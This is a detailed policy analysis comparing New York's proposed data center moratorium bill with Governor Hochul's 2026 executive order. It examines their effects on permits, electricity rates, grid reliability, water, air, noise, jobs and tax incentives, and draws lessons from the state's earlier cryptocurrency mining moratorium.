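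However, a town could accept much less. If two towns wanted the same data center, the developer could ask each for a better offer, and neither could count on the state to enforce the recommended amount. Hodgson Russ thought it unclear whether the framework would become part of state regulations or remain a resource for local governments. The bill, by contrast, would make payments compulsory but set no minimum.

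Groups that commented on the outline disagreed about who should benefit. In its *Recommendations for ESD's Community Investment Framework for Governor's Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the government watchdog Reinvent Albany wanted the framework to steer developers' money toward "place-based and community-wide measures" and opposed "goodies to buy off individual residents". The Building Decarbonization Coalition's *Data Center Community Investment Fund Framework* (2026), a letter that 46 other organizations signed, asked ESD to explicitly include heat pumps, batteries, rooftop solar and electric vehicle chargers for homes. ESD's outline mentions weatherization and energy efficiency under housing, so it already allows some home improvements. The bill is closer to the coalition's position because it would require data centers to pay for household equipment as well as community projects.

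DPS must also consider ways to protect other customers from the cost of serving data centers, possibly through a New York Grid Acceleration Fund. Data centers might have to contribute money upfront, use less power when the grid is strained, support new clean power, and pay into an insurance pool.

The insurance pool, which DPS has to consider but not create, could solve a problem that the bill doesn't solve. If a data center closed and left its utility with $83 million in unrecovered costs, the bill's separate rates would shift those costs to the utility's other large data centers, if it had any. A statewide pool could spread the loss more widely. If 20 data centers had each paid in $5 million, the pool would have $100 million, enough to cover the full loss.

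The order also requires DPS to form a Data Center Interconnection Working Group. The group's topics include who should pay for new lines and for enough power plants to serve data centers. Separately, DEC, DPS and the PSC must evaluate whether they need new regulations, reporting requirements or guidance on data centers' water and energy use. This review could lead to binding rules, but the agencies could decide the existing ones are good enough.

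### What is PSC Case 26-E-0045?

Much of the work on electricity is being done in a case that the PSC opened on 12 February 2026, five months before the order. Hochul had announced the Energize NY Development program in January, in her State of the State address. The program has two somewhat conflicting aims: to connect factories and other large users to the grid faster, and to make sure that those users, especially data centers, pay their share of the costs.

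In its opening order, the New York Public Service Commission expressed some doubt about data centers, saying that they "often do not provide the same economic development or job creation opportunities" as other industries. It raised the possibility of stricter terms for them, including long-term contracts, special charges, limits on their power use during shortages, and a duty to supply their own generation or storage. It also asked for comments on how to forecast demand accurately and reuse waste heat.

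These terms could achieve much of what the bill's separate rate class would, possibly sooner, since the bill gives utilities until June 2030. The PSC has not yet decided what size of customer counts as a "large load", so its rules could also apply to data centers below the order's 50 MW threshold. But it has not committed to any of these terms.

DPS staff must hold at least one technical conference, where experts and interested groups discuss the problem, by 31 December 2026. They must publish a white paper with recommendations by 12 February 2027. The white paper will not bind anyone until the commissioners act on it, and the commissioners must first allow public comment, usually for 60 days. They are therefore unlikely to adopt rules before mid-April. The PSC's secretary can extend the deadlines.

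### What has the state finished so far?

By 5 December 2026, the state had collected comments and published the framework outline, but it does not appear to have completed any of the main tasks.

| Task | Due date | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in Case 26-E-0045 | 13 April and 13 May 2026 | Both rounds closed |
| Comments on the framework outline | 13 August 2026 | Closed |
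| Final Community Investment Framework | 12 September 2026 | Apparently not published |
| Interconnection working group | 12 September 2026 | Unclear whether DPS has formed it |
| Technical conference | 31 December 2026 | Unclear whether DPS has held it |
| White paper | 12 February 2027 | Not yet due |
| Final GEIS and findings | No fixed date | Not finished |

Reinvent Albany said the final framework was due in November, while Hodgson Russ and DLA Piper described a 60-day deadline, which fell on 12 September. Empire State Development seems to have missed both dates. A late framework would not extend the pause, because only the generic environmental impact statement and its findings can end it, but towns now negotiating with developers have only the outline to work from.

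### How do the two pauses compare?

| | Executive order | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 14 July 2026 | Only if it becomes law |
| Smallest data center paused | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| DEC approvals paused | Discretionary approvals for construction or expansion | Almost any new approval, including registrations |
| Applications caught | Those not complete by 14 July 2026 | Those DEC has not approved when the bill takes effect |
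| Projects under construction | No exemption | Exempt |
| Other exemptions | Facilities mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care | Permit renewals and modifications; public research institutions |
| Duration | Until DPS submits its GEIS and findings | One year |
| Rules after the pause | None yet; agencies must consider some | Binding rules on rates, energy, labor and host communities |
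| How to end the pause early | The governor revokes the order | The Legislature passes another law |

The bill would be harder to undo. Hochul or a later governor could cancel the order in a day, while repealing the bill would take a vote of both houses and usually the governor's signature.

The bill would also have a firmer legal basis than the governor's order. Davis Wright Tremaine questioned whether a governor can suspend permit processing, and whether the order creates new requirements without the formal process for making regulations. Existing law gives DEC 15 days to decide whether many kinds of application are complete, and treats an application as complete if DEC misses the deadline. A developer could argue that only the Legislature can suspend that rule. That argument would not work against the bill, because the Legislature clearly has the power to change permit law.

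The order would stay in effect if Hochul signed the bill. If she signed it on 20 December 2026, a new 60 MW project would have to wait until 20 December 2027 or until DPS issued its findings, whichever came later. DPS and DEC would also have to produce separate, overlapping studies unless lawmakers combined them.

### How would five projects fare?

A new 15 MW data center would be too small for either pause. Under the bill, its owner would still have to meet the renewable power rules and pay prevailing wages during construction, while the order imposes no requirements on it. The bill's pause could apply if the same owner already had another 5 MW at the site, since the bill would count the whole site as a large data center.

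A new 30 MW data center can get its permits now because it is below the order's threshold. The bill does cover data centers of that size, and for one year it would stop DEC from issuing any permits the project still needed. If the developer already had every approval it needed when Hochul signed the bill, it could still build, since the bill does not cancel existing permits.

If a 60 MW data center's applications were all complete by 14 July, the order doesn't cover it, and DEC can decide the applications as usual. The bill would stop DEC from approving them unless construction had already begun. But DEC usually has 90 days to decide, so it should have decided most of these applications by mid-October. Among these projects, the bill would mainly affect those that needed a hearing, which can take longer. Under the order, one incomplete air permit application could hold up the whole project,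 so the developer has to check each application separately.

The governor's order is stricter than the bill for a 60 MW data center under construction. The bill would exempt the project, but the order has no such exemption, according to DLA Piper. If the developer still needed a discretionary permit and its application was incomplete on 14 July, DEC would hold the permit even if the building were half finished. Signing the bill would not release the permit, because the bill's exemption applies only to its own moratorium.

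The developer might claim a vested right, which in New York can let an owner who has done substantial work under a valid permit finish the project under the old rules. The claim would be weaker if the developer had started work without a permit it knew it would need. Most developers get their main permits before they build, so this case is probably uncommon.

A permit renewal for an existing data center would probably be allowed under either measure. The bill exempts renewals from its moratorium, although its separate hearing rule might still delay them. The order covers only construction and expansion and does not mention renewals. Kosek and Lee still advised owners with construction underway to confirm DEC's position, because the department could interpret the order more broadly than its text supports.

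### Why do lawmakers say the moratorium does not go far enough?

In Dalban's headline of 2 December, New York lawmakers say that "the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough". That moratorium is the governor's executive order, the only statewide one in force at the time. The line below the headline describes the bill separately, as legislation still on its way to the governor that residents and environmental advocates want her to sign. The lawmakers were asking for the bill in addition to the order.

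Hughes reported in early September that a group of legislators had spent the previous month touring possible data center sites to build support for the bill. He described the bill as the more restrictive moratorium.

Kelles called the order "a step in the right direction" but criticized its higher threshold and the shorter list of subjects for the state's study. The shorter list is a fairly minor problem. Davis Wright Tremaine quoted the order as requiring a study of impacts "including" the listed ones, so DPS could add farmland or electronic waste. The study of air quality and noise should also cover some effects on health.

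Kelles's objection about electricity bills is stronger. The order directs DPS to consider ways to protect customers, while the bill would require a separate rate class. DPS could comply with the order by considering a Grid Acceleration Fund for a year and then rejecting it, which would leave households no better protected than before. Kelles slightly overstated the bill's reach when she included wastewater costs in the new rate class. The bill's rate sections cover electricity, gas and water supply, and its host community program deals with wastewater.

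The order's rules on community benefits have the same weakness. A town with an experienced lawyer might use them to get a good deal, but a small town that badly wanted the tax revenue might not. The bill would at least require the developer to pay something.

The criticism is less convincing about the pause itself. For data centers of 50 MW or more, which account for most of the proposed demand, the order is already in force, covers some projects the bill would exempt, and lasts until the study is done. Lawmakers therefore have a better argument for the bill's permanent rules than for its moratorium, except on projects between 20 and 50 MW.

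### Why did Hochul act by order?

Hochul's staff said she used an order to move as quickly as possible while continuing to work with the Legislature, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). Kosek and Lee reported that her office also called the bill complex and said it needed more work.

Speed only partly explains why Hochul used an order. The bill would have taken effect immediately, and she could have asked the legislature for it and signed it in June or July. But she could not have signed only the moratorium and left out the permanent rules on power, labor and community payments. The order let her stop the largest projects that day and negotiate over the rest later.

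Her office was right that the bill needs work, especially on its hearing rule and its undefined exemption for projects under construction. But those flaws are reasons to amend the bill, and they do not explain why the order starts at 50 MW instead of 20.

The order was also politically useful to Hochul. She was on the ballot in November, and it let her campaign on the country's first statewide moratorium before she had decided on the bill. Axios described data centers as one of the most heated issues of the midterm elections and suggested that other Democratic governors might copy her approach.

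### What does she plan to do about tax breaks?

Neither the order nor the bill would end tax breaks for data centers. New York exempts much of the equipment in internet data centers from sales tax, and county development agencies can reduce a project's property taxes. The bill would only require developers to disclose their incentives at public hearings and require DEC to add up the public money in its report.

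When Hochul issued the order, she also announced plans to pursue legislation on tax incentives for hyperscale data centers in the 2027 session, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Her plans also cover who pays for new infrastructure, which overlaps with the bill's rate rules. The session runs from January to June, so lawmakers could consider her proposals before the GEIS is finished. It is unclear whether she wants to repeal the tax breaks, limit them or attach conditions.

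The tax incentives could be larger than any contribution in the Community Investment Framework. In the town of Alabama, Stream asked for $801 million in tax incentives, while ESD's recommended contribution would be $500 million. If Stream received the full incentives and paid the full contribution, it would receive $301 million more than it paid.

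## Does the evidence support the arguments for and against the bill?

Both sides have exaggerated. Data centers have raised power costs in the mid-Atlantic states, but probably not across the country as a whole, and they are only one of several causes of New York's projected power shortage. Opponents are right that a pause puts construction jobs and tax revenue at risk. But data centers employ few people once they open, and opponents have not shown how many projects a one-year pause would drive away.

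### Do data centers raise household electricity bills?

In July, Food & Water Watch (2026) and about 100 other organizations sent Hochul a letter urging her to sign the bill. They warned of "skyrocketing electric bills" and noted that New York's residential rates rose 43% between 2020 and 2025. NYPIRG went further and claimed that data centers are "driving up utility rates all across the nation".

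Data centers can't have caused much of New York's 43% rise, because only about 500 MW of large loads opened in the state in the past decade. The letter claims only that new data centers would make the trend worse. Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* said that New Yorkers are "already paying triple for energy from previous years", which is hard to reconcile with the 43% figure.

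The national claim is also doubtful. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found that data centers modestly lowered average household rates in the United States from 2015 to 2024. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from utilities, which generally welcome data centers as customers.

A simple comparison of states could be misleading, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. The researchers needed something that influenced where companies built data centers but had no other connection to recent electricity prices. They chose the length of interstate highway that the federal government planned in each state in 1947. Companies later laid fiber-optic cable along those highways, and data centers need fast connections. They then estimated an equation of roughly this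 form:

log(household revenue) = a × log(household electricity sales) + b × data center growth + controls + state effect + year effect

The equation holds sales constant, so any change in revenue is a change in the average price, and b measures how much of that change data centers caused. A 10% increase in data center capacity lowered household prices by about 0.4%. Data center growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered them by about 6% for the average customer, or $9 on a $150 monthly bill.

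Data centers can lower electricity rates because much of an electricity bill pays for fixed costs. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 10 million MWh, so each MWh has to cover $100. If data centers buy another 1 million MWh and add $50 million in fixed costs, each MWh has to cover only about $95.

The study has weaknesses. Highway mileage was a fairly weak predictor of data center growth. Its F statistic was 7.8, and economists usually want at least 10. However, a test designed for weak predictors also ruled out a price increase. States with more planned highways may also differ in other ways, such as how easily companies can build power plants.

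The best evidence on the other side comes from PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that oversees PJM's markets, attributed $29.4 billion (46.2%) of the cost of the last four auctions to data centers.

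In the first half of 2026, those charges made up $11.11 of the $114.50 total cost of each megawatt-hour of wholesale power. A household using 700 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $7.80 more each month if its utility passed on the full amount.

Data centers' effect on these auctions does not explain most of the recent increase in wholesale power costs, though. Wholesale power cost 50% more than in the first half of 2025, and about three fifths of the increase came from the price of energy itself, which was extremely high in January. Data centers may have contributed to that too, but the monitor's estimate leaves out their effect on energy and transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026). The $29.4 billion does, however, include charges that data centers pay themselves.

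Customers are also paying for data centers that do not exist yet. Utility Dive reported that data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the cost of PJM's December 2025 auction, including about $6.2 billion for unbuilt data centers that might open in time for the year the auction covered. Earthjustice's worry about paying to power facilities that "may never materialize" is therefore reasonable, at least in a market that buys capacity years ahead based on forecasts.

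### How can both findings be right?

The two findings cover different years, places and parts of the bill.

| | Watten and colleagues | Monitoring Analytics |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The 48 contiguous states | PJM's region |
| Period | 2015 to 2024 | Auctions for June 2025 to May 2029 |
| What they measured | Average household rates | Capacity charges |
| Effect of data centers | Rates about 6% lower after growth from 2019 to 2024 | 46.2% of the charges |

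The national study ends before customers began paying the auction prices that the PJM monitor examined. It also covers ten years of slower construction, when companies added 21.3 GW of data center capacity and the grid usually had room for it. Data centers now use about 4.5% of the country's electricity, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects them to use 9.5% to 15% by 2030, according to *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026).

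Comparing states can also miss costs that they share. If a data center in Virginia raises capacity prices equally in Virginia and New Jersey, a comparison of the two states would show no effect. Watten and his coauthors found no significant effect on neighboring states but acknowledged that this test was quite weak.

The most important difference is whether companies can build new supply quickly and cheaply. Watten and colleagues warned that shortages of turbines and transformers, tariffs on solar equipment, or slow permits could reverse their result. PJM seems to have reached that point. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, says that obstacles outside the market were slowing new supply. PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 222 GW in 2036. Its shortfall against its reserve target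 grew from about 210 MW in one auction to about 6,520 MW in the next (Utility Dive, 2026).

Other research fits this explanation. A 2025 Berkeley Lab study found that prices tended to rise less in states where electricity use grew. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consulting firm E3, noted that PJM was an exception. It also cited a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates after the first data center opened in some US counties. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) combined county records of data center buildings and power plants from 2010 to 2024 and identified a "grid construction lag" three years after a county's first data center. Prices could rise during such a lag and fall later.

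### What would probably happen to bills in New York?

New York's electricity supply is tight, like PJM's. NYISO reported that 4.4 GW of generating capacity has shut down since 2019, while new plants and upgrades have added only 2.9 GW. The state's margin of spare capacity in summer was 417 MW in 2026, down from 2,227 MW earlier in the past decade. A large new customer is therefore more likely to raise prices in New York now than it was in most of the country before 2024.

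However, New York expects much less new demand than PJM. PJM's latest auction assumed 21,470 MW of data centers, equal to about 14% of this year's summer peak. NYISO expects about 1,700 MW of new computing facilities by 2036, or about 5% of New York's peak. PJM's experience is still a warning of what could happen in New York, but its dollar figures would be a poor forecast.

Supply could also grow to meet the new demand. NYSEIA, the solar trade group, argues that small solar and battery projects are the quickest way to offset that demand, and says New York has added about 1 GW of small energy projects in each of the past two years. But solar panels in the state average about 15% of their full output, so it would take about 11 GW of them to generate as much energy as 1,700 MW of data centers would use running constantly. Batteries would have to supply the power at night, and meeting the demand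 would be even harder in winter.

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) found that higher wholesale prices added more to household electricity costs than reinforcing the grid did. If the same is true in New York, households could pay more for power even if utilities charged data centers for every new substation. The yearly price adjustment would then be the part of the bill that matters most to households, but it is also the hardest part to calculate.

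### How much of the projected power shortage comes from data centers?

Supporters also say data centers threaten the grid's reliability. The Business Council of New York State replies that the state's own limits on energy supply caused the problem, and that data centers have only helped expose it.

The latest detailed forecast is *2026 RNA* (Popa and Burrell, 2026), a draft that NYISO's planners presented in July. It projects that the state will be about 200 MW short of the supply it needs in 2033 and more than 1,800 MW short in 2036. New York plans for supply to fall short on no more than one day in ten years, on average, but the draft projects a rate of about six days in ten years by 2036.

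The planners gave several causes for the shortage but did not say how much each contributed. These are the main changes they assumed, with large loads divided into computing and other uses based on the estimate of 1,700 MW for computing.

| Change by 2036 | Size (MW) |
|---|---|
| New computing facilities | about 1,700 |
| Other new large loads, such as factories | about 1,000 |
| Risk of losing aging power plants | about 2,600 |
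| Planned closure of small state-owned gas plants | 517 |
| Less emergency power from neighboring regions | about 1,000 |

Computing makes up about a quarter of this total. This share is rough because the table leaves out growth from electric heating and cars, as well as about 6,200 MW of new solar, wind and storage. But either removing the computing facilities or keeping the aging plants open would eliminate nearly all of the 2036 shortage. Supporters and the Business Council can therefore each point to a cause large enough to account for most of the shortage.

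New York City has a separate shortage that begins in 2031 at about 130 MW. The planners attributed it to the closure of the small gas plants, the risk of losing older ones, and growing demand, so upstate data centers have little to do with its start. NYISO's *2025 Q3 Short Term Reliability Process Report* projected earlier shortages, in every year from 2026 to 2030, unless developers finish the projects meant to prevent them.

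The food and environmental groups' letter also said that proposed data centers would use twice as much energy as all of New York's households, but they would use that much only if companies built most of the projects in NYISO's queue.

A one-year moratorium would do little about a shortage that begins in 2033, since a project could start a year late and still open before then. Requiring data centers to use less power in emergencies would help more. In the July draft, the state runs short for an average of only about two hours a year in 2036, after operators have used all their emergency measures. If 1,700 MW of data centers could switch to batteries during those hours, they would contribute little to the shortage. They might have to switch more often, because grid operators would want the data centers' help before using up reserves. NYISO also cautioned that many data centers may be unable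 to cut their use much, although AI training can be easier to interrupt than a bank's payment system.

### How much water do data centers use?

The groups' letter warned of "enormous water withdrawals". The phrase is fair for large data centers that cool by evaporating water, but not for those with air-cooled closed loops.

Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. A data center that ran constantly at 20 MW and removed all its heat this way would evaporate about 190,000 gallons a day, roughly what 600 homes use. At 500 MW, it would evaporate about 4.7 million gallons a day. Cooling towers need additional water to flush out the minerals that evaporation leaves behind. These are high estimates for upstate New York, where cold air can do much of the cooling for many months.

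A closed loop avoids nearly all of this but uses more electricity. If air cooling raised a 20 MW data center's electricity use by 10%, the extra 2 MW would be enough to supply about 2,100 homes using 700 kilowatt-hours a month each. Some of the power plants generating that extra electricity would also evaporate water, though usually somewhere else.

The local water supply matters more than the statewide average. Using more electricity to save water makes sense in a small town with one overdrawn well, but perhaps not beside a Great Lake if the discharge is clean. New York has plenty of water overall, and the argument about water use supports the bill's rules on cooling and local water systems better than it supports halting every large project.

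### How much would they pollute the air?

Backup generators pollute mostly when operators test them. A 500 MW campus would need at least 167 diesel generators of 3 MW each. If each one emitted as much as the federal limit for large emergency engines allows and ran at full power for 20 hours a year, they would emit about 70 tons of pollution, mainly nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. That is a significant local source, though below the 100-ton threshold that usually defines a major source upstate. Another 50 hours during power shortages would add nearly 180 tons. This is a good reason to prefer batteries if regulators want data centers to disconnect from the grid in emergencies.

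A data center that generates its own power from natural gas is a bigger concern. Running 100 MW of gas generation all year would emit about 350,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide, at 0.4 metric tons per MWh. Buying power from the grid could cause similar emissions if gas plants supplied the extra electricity, but an on-site plant would release nitrogen oxides near the host community.

Data centers could also worsen air pollution far from their sites by keeping old power plants running. During a heat wave in June 2025, old gas turbines produced about 2.5% of the energy from New York City's power plants but 28% of their nitrogen oxides, according to NYISO. The letter's signers argue that such pollution often falls on low-income and Black, Brown and Indigenous neighborhoods that already have high rates of asthma. Their concern is valid if new demand delays the closure of the oldest plants. NYISO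 would prefer to replace those plants with modern gas plants, which would cut their emissions of nitrogen oxides by more than 85%. Many of the bill's supporters would oppose that because it would extend the state's use of gas.

### Are data centers too loud?

How much noise a data center's neighbors hear depends heavily on its design and how far away they live. Most of the noise comes from fans and chillers, which run day and night, and from generators during tests.

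Sound from a single source in the open falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Equipment that measured 65 decibels at 100 feet would therefore measure about 53 at 400 feet and 37 at half a mile. At 800 feet, the level would be about 47 decibels, which is within a nighttime limit of 50. But background noise on a still night in the country can be near 30 decibels, so residents at that distance could hear the hum clearly. Standard measurements also give less weight to low-pitched sound, which passes through walls more easily.

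This means that a developer and its neighbors can both be right about noise. King (2026), in *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers*, quoted Mark Masse, who leads the Genesee County Economic Development Center, as saying that Stream's campus in the town of Alabama should meet "all applicable local noise thresholds". Masse's agency runs the industrial park and wants the project there. When he said this in June, three noise studies were still underway, and he also said that construction could start within weeks of local approval. Finishing the studies before construction would be sensible, because cooling equipment is much cheaper to move on a drawing than after it is installed.

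### How many jobs and how much tax revenue are at stake?

Most data center jobs are in construction, so it makes sense that the building trades unions opposed the bill as a threat to their members' work. The bill's wage and apprenticeship rules would help their members only on projects that go ahead.

Whether the unions are right depends on how many projects the pause would cancel rather than delay. Suppose a campus would employ 1,000 construction workers for two years, or 2,000 worker-years. If construction starts a year late, those workers have to find other jobs in the meantime, but the campus eventually provides the same amount of work. If the pause creates a 20% chance that the developer will leave, the expected loss is 400 worker-years. Opponents have not published good evidence of how likely developers are to leave. The Business Council's memo predicts "significant adverse economic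 development impacts" but does not estimate lost jobs or investment.

The letter's claim that data centers create "few permanent jobs" is accurate when jobs are compared with cost, even using the Niagara Falls developer's own figures. Most of the money goes into computers and electrical equipment, which take few people to run.

The subsidies can be very large because New York's tax breaks often depend on how much a company spends, so a project with expensive equipment can get a large tax break even if it employs few people. An 8% sales tax on $10 billion of servers would be $800 million, close to the $801 million in tax incentives that Stream requested for its campus in the town of Alabama. If that campus employed 550 people, as many as the Niagara Falls developer promises, the incentives would equal about $1.5 million per job.

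Defenders of these incentives usually argue that the government gives up money it would never have received if the developer had gone elsewhere. That may be true of some projects, but it is hard to check, and a company has good reason to say it needs the tax break. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate subsidies, told King that lawmakers' proposals to pause or end the incentives reflected a need for "greater scrutiny" of the industry. The bill would leave the tax breaks in place, so a moratorium is a poor way to address complaints about them.

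Property taxes are a better argument for data centers. A large campus adds few children to local schools and little traffic to the roads after construction, so even a heavily discounted payment can leave a small town better off. The benefit depends on the terms the town negotiates and, if the payments are tied to the value of the computers, on how fast that value falls.

One of the Business Council's better objections is that DEC's statewide report would leave out economic effects, which state environmental reviews normally weigh. The bill requires DEC to count the public money data centers receive, but not the jobs and tax revenue they provide. Lawmakers would therefore have incomplete information for deciding whether a project was worthwhile.

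### Could regulators act without a pause?

The Business Council accepts that New York needs new rules for large electricity users. It expects the PSC to adopt some through its existing proceeding, possibly including financial guarantees and community benefit agreements. The council called the moratorium "delay for the sake of delay" because DEC's report would come out after the moratorium ended. Smythe Anderson of the Digital Power Network, which represents bitcoin miners and other digital infrastructure companies, told King that projects of this size already go through many reviews.

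Regulators are already working on several of these problems. The PSC could adopt new terms for large users as early as spring 2027. JD Supra described changes NYISO is considering to how it studies large loads. These changes are meant to protect reliability and make the process more predictable. NYSEIA pointed out that the state could also adapt the standard deadlines and cost estimates it uses for connecting solar and battery projects.

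Supporters answer that the rules will come too late if developers get their approvals first. Gonzalez said the pause was needed "so that we can plan for our energy future". The concern about timing was realistic in June, because the PSC's proposals were at least eight months away and Masse said construction in the town of Alabama could begin within weeks.

But delay matters much more for some rules than for others. The PSC can change what a data center pays for electricity after it opens, and the bill would put existing data centers in the new rate class. Setting rates a year late might cost other customers some money, but it would lock in the old rates for decades only if a utility had signed a long contract. By contrast, nobody can easily move a campus off farmland, rearrange its buildings to shield neighbors from noise, or recover the money a utility has spent on a substation for a company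 that never arrives. Replacing a cooling system is possible but expensive.

The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for decisions about sites, buildings and power lines. Even for these, a pause helps only if the state uses the time to write better rules, and the bill would let DEC resume issuing permits before the department's report was due. The executive order has also weakened the case for the bill's moratorium, because it already holds back most of the largest projects. The bill would extend the pause to data centers between 20 and 50 MW, which could still cause serious problems for a small town but would have less effect on statewide power prices.

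The cost of a pause depends on how much a developer has already spent. If Stream bought its land for $142 million with financing at 8% a year, a one-year wait would cost about $11 million on the land alone, which is small compared with a $19.4 billion campus. Losing a tenant that needs computers soon would cost far more, and a developer probably couldn't make up for that by building the same campus a year later.

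### Would the projects move to other states?

Some developers would probably build elsewhere if New York imposed a moratorium. Anderson said that with a moratorium, the state tells companies "we're not open for business here in New York". Many developers consider several sites at once, and a company that wants to train AI models can do so almost anywhere with enough power and good fiber connections. A data center that serves Wall Street trading firms or New York hospitals has more reason to stay nearby, since distance slows the connection. Niagara's hydropower and upstate New York's cool climate are also hard to find elsewhere.

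A one-year pause is short compared with the time it takes to plan a large campus, find equipment and connect it to the grid, and a developer that started again in another state might lose more than a year. But companies cannot be sure the pause will end after a year, especially since lawmakers originally wanted three. The permanent rules could influence where a company builds more than the pause does, because they would affect its costs for as long as the data center operated.

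If a project left, New York would lose the project's jobs and tax revenue but avoid most of its local effects. The neighboring PJM grid would be a likely destination, and New York would still be exposed to some of the effects there because it trades power with PJM and relies on neighboring regions for help in emergencies. Popa and Burrell forecast that without that help, the state would miss its reliability standard every year from 2027 to 2036. Another large data center in Pennsylvania could leave PJM with less power to spare when New York needs it.

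The bill could raise or lower greenhouse gas emissions. Upstate New York gets most of its electricity from hydropower and nuclear plants, while PJM burns much more gas and coal, which suggests that moving a data center to PJM would raise emissions. But existing customers already use most of upstate's clean power, so a new data center there could also cause gas plants to run more. Keeping the project in New York would clearly be better for the climate only if its owner paid for enough new clean power to run it. The bill's rule on on-site generation would require some, but rooftop panels usually supply only a small share of a large data center's electricity.

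## How have similar pauses fared in New York, in other states and in court?

New York has tried a similar pause once before, in 2022, when it paused permits for some cryptocurrency mines while DEC studied the industry. That pause ended before DEC published even a draft of its study. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide data center moratorium in April 2026, and in August the governor of Texas ordered a halt that works through grid connections. No developer appears to have sued over Hochul's order.

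### What did the cryptocurrency moratorium freeze?

Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies use proof of work, a method in which computers compete to solve puzzles and the winner earns new coins. The puzzles get harder as more computers join, so this process, known as mining, uses a lot of electricity. A few companies in upstate New York powered their mines directly from gas-fired plants.

In June 2022, the Legislature finished passing a bill to limit cryptocurrency mining at fossil-fuel power plants. Hochul signed it on 22 November, two weeks after she won that year's election. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2021) barred DEC for two years from issuing new air permits to fossil-fuel plants that supplied proof-of-work mines on site. DEC could still renew a plant's permit unless the renewal would let the mine use more electricity. The law did not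 affect mines that took all their power from the grid or applications filed before it took effect.

DEC also had to write a generic environmental impact statement on the industry. The final version was due within one year, by 22 November 2023, after 120 days of public comment and hearings in eight regions. This design was better than the current bill's because lawmakers would have had the finished study for a year before the pause ended.

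DEC missed the deadline. Earthjustice complained in October 2024 that there was still no study (*New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month*, 2024). The moratorium expired that November, and DEC released a draft in May 2025, 18 months after the final version was due. Reinvent Albany (2025) joined Earthjustice and other groups in urging the department to finish the study as soon as possible. DEC does not appear to have published a final version by 5 December 2026, more than three years after the deadline.

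The draft relied on limited data, a problem that could also affect the data center studies. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025), mines do not have to report their electricity demand, and DEC found relevant public information on only 11 of them. DEC assumed that all 11 used proof of work and ran at full capacity, and estimated that they emitted three million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Because of those assumptions, the figure is closer to an upper limit for the 11 mines than a measurement of their emissions.

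The draft's policy options included reusing waste heat, requiring power from zero-emission sources, and having mines cut their electricity use when the grid is strained. Versions of the first two are in the data center bill, but the draft came too late to guide any decision DEC made during the moratorium.

### What happened to the power plants?

The state's two best-known mining plants both kept running.

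Greenidge Generation began mining bitcoin in 2020 at its 107 MW gas plant on Seneca Lake. In June 2022, before the moratorium existed, DEC refused to renew the plant's air permit, saying the plant did not comply with the state's climate law. The moratorium did not apply to Greenidge because the company had already applied to renew the permit. The plant stayed open while Greenidge fought the decision, and a state judge threw out the denial in November 2024, according to The Energy Mag's *Court Sides with Greenidge, Invalidating DEC’s Denial of Bitcoin Mining Permit* (2024).

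The two sides settled a year later. The plant could run for at least five more years, according to French and Zhang's *Hochul administration approves permit deal for gas-powered cryptocurrency miner* (2025). In return, Greenidge agreed to cut its emissions by 44%, or 282,000 tons of carbon dioxide, by 2030, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Cryptominers in Finger Lakes region will get a new air permit* (2025), though the agreement did not specify how.

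The other plant is in North Tonawanda, near Buffalo. Before the cryptocurrency company Digihost bought it, the plant supplied the grid only occasionally and produced between 0.9% and 4% of its maximum annual output. Digihost started mining there in early 2023, during the first months of the moratorium, and ran the plant around the clock. It told DEC it planned to emit 312,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year. The pause could not prevent this because it restricted new permits, and Digihost was using an existing plant.

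Opponents did better in court. The PSC approved the plant's sale in 2022 without fully examining its effect on emissions. A state appeals court has since ruled that the commission must do so (Earthjustice, *Appeals Court Delivers Blow to North Tonawanda Crypto Operation*), but the mine had been running for years by then.

Greenidge is now testing the data center pause in a similar way. *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026) reported in July that the company had renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power and planned to develop its site as a data center. It has asked for another 200 MW from the grid, which would nearly triple the power available there. DEC would not say whether Hochul's order applied, but said it had received no new applications about the change.

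That answer matters because the order works by holding applications. If Vulcan can replace its mining computers without a new discretionary permit, DEC has no application to hold. Adding 200 MW without such a permit would be harder, especially if it required new buildings.

Signing the bill might not settle whether it covers Vulcan's conversion. A bitcoin mine probably counts as a data center under the bill's definition, so Vulcan could argue that its site is an existing data center that is only replacing its computers. The bill also lets DEC modify permits it has already issued. If lawmakers want the bill to cover conversions like this one, they should amend it to say so.

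### What does this suggest about the new deadlines?

DEC took about 30 months to produce the cryptocurrency draft. The table applies the same pace to the data center studies, again assuming that Hochul signs the bill on 20 December 2026.

| | Cryptocurrency law | Bill | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of pause | Two years | One year | Until the state finishes its study |
| Final study due | One year after signing | 18 months after signing | No fixed date |
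| Draft after 30 months | May 2025 | June 2029 | January 2029 |
| Pause over by then? | Yes, for six months | Yes, for 18 months | No, unless the governor revokes the order |

To meet the bill's deadline, DEC would have to post its draft within about 14 months, less than half the time it took before, and cover a broader subject.

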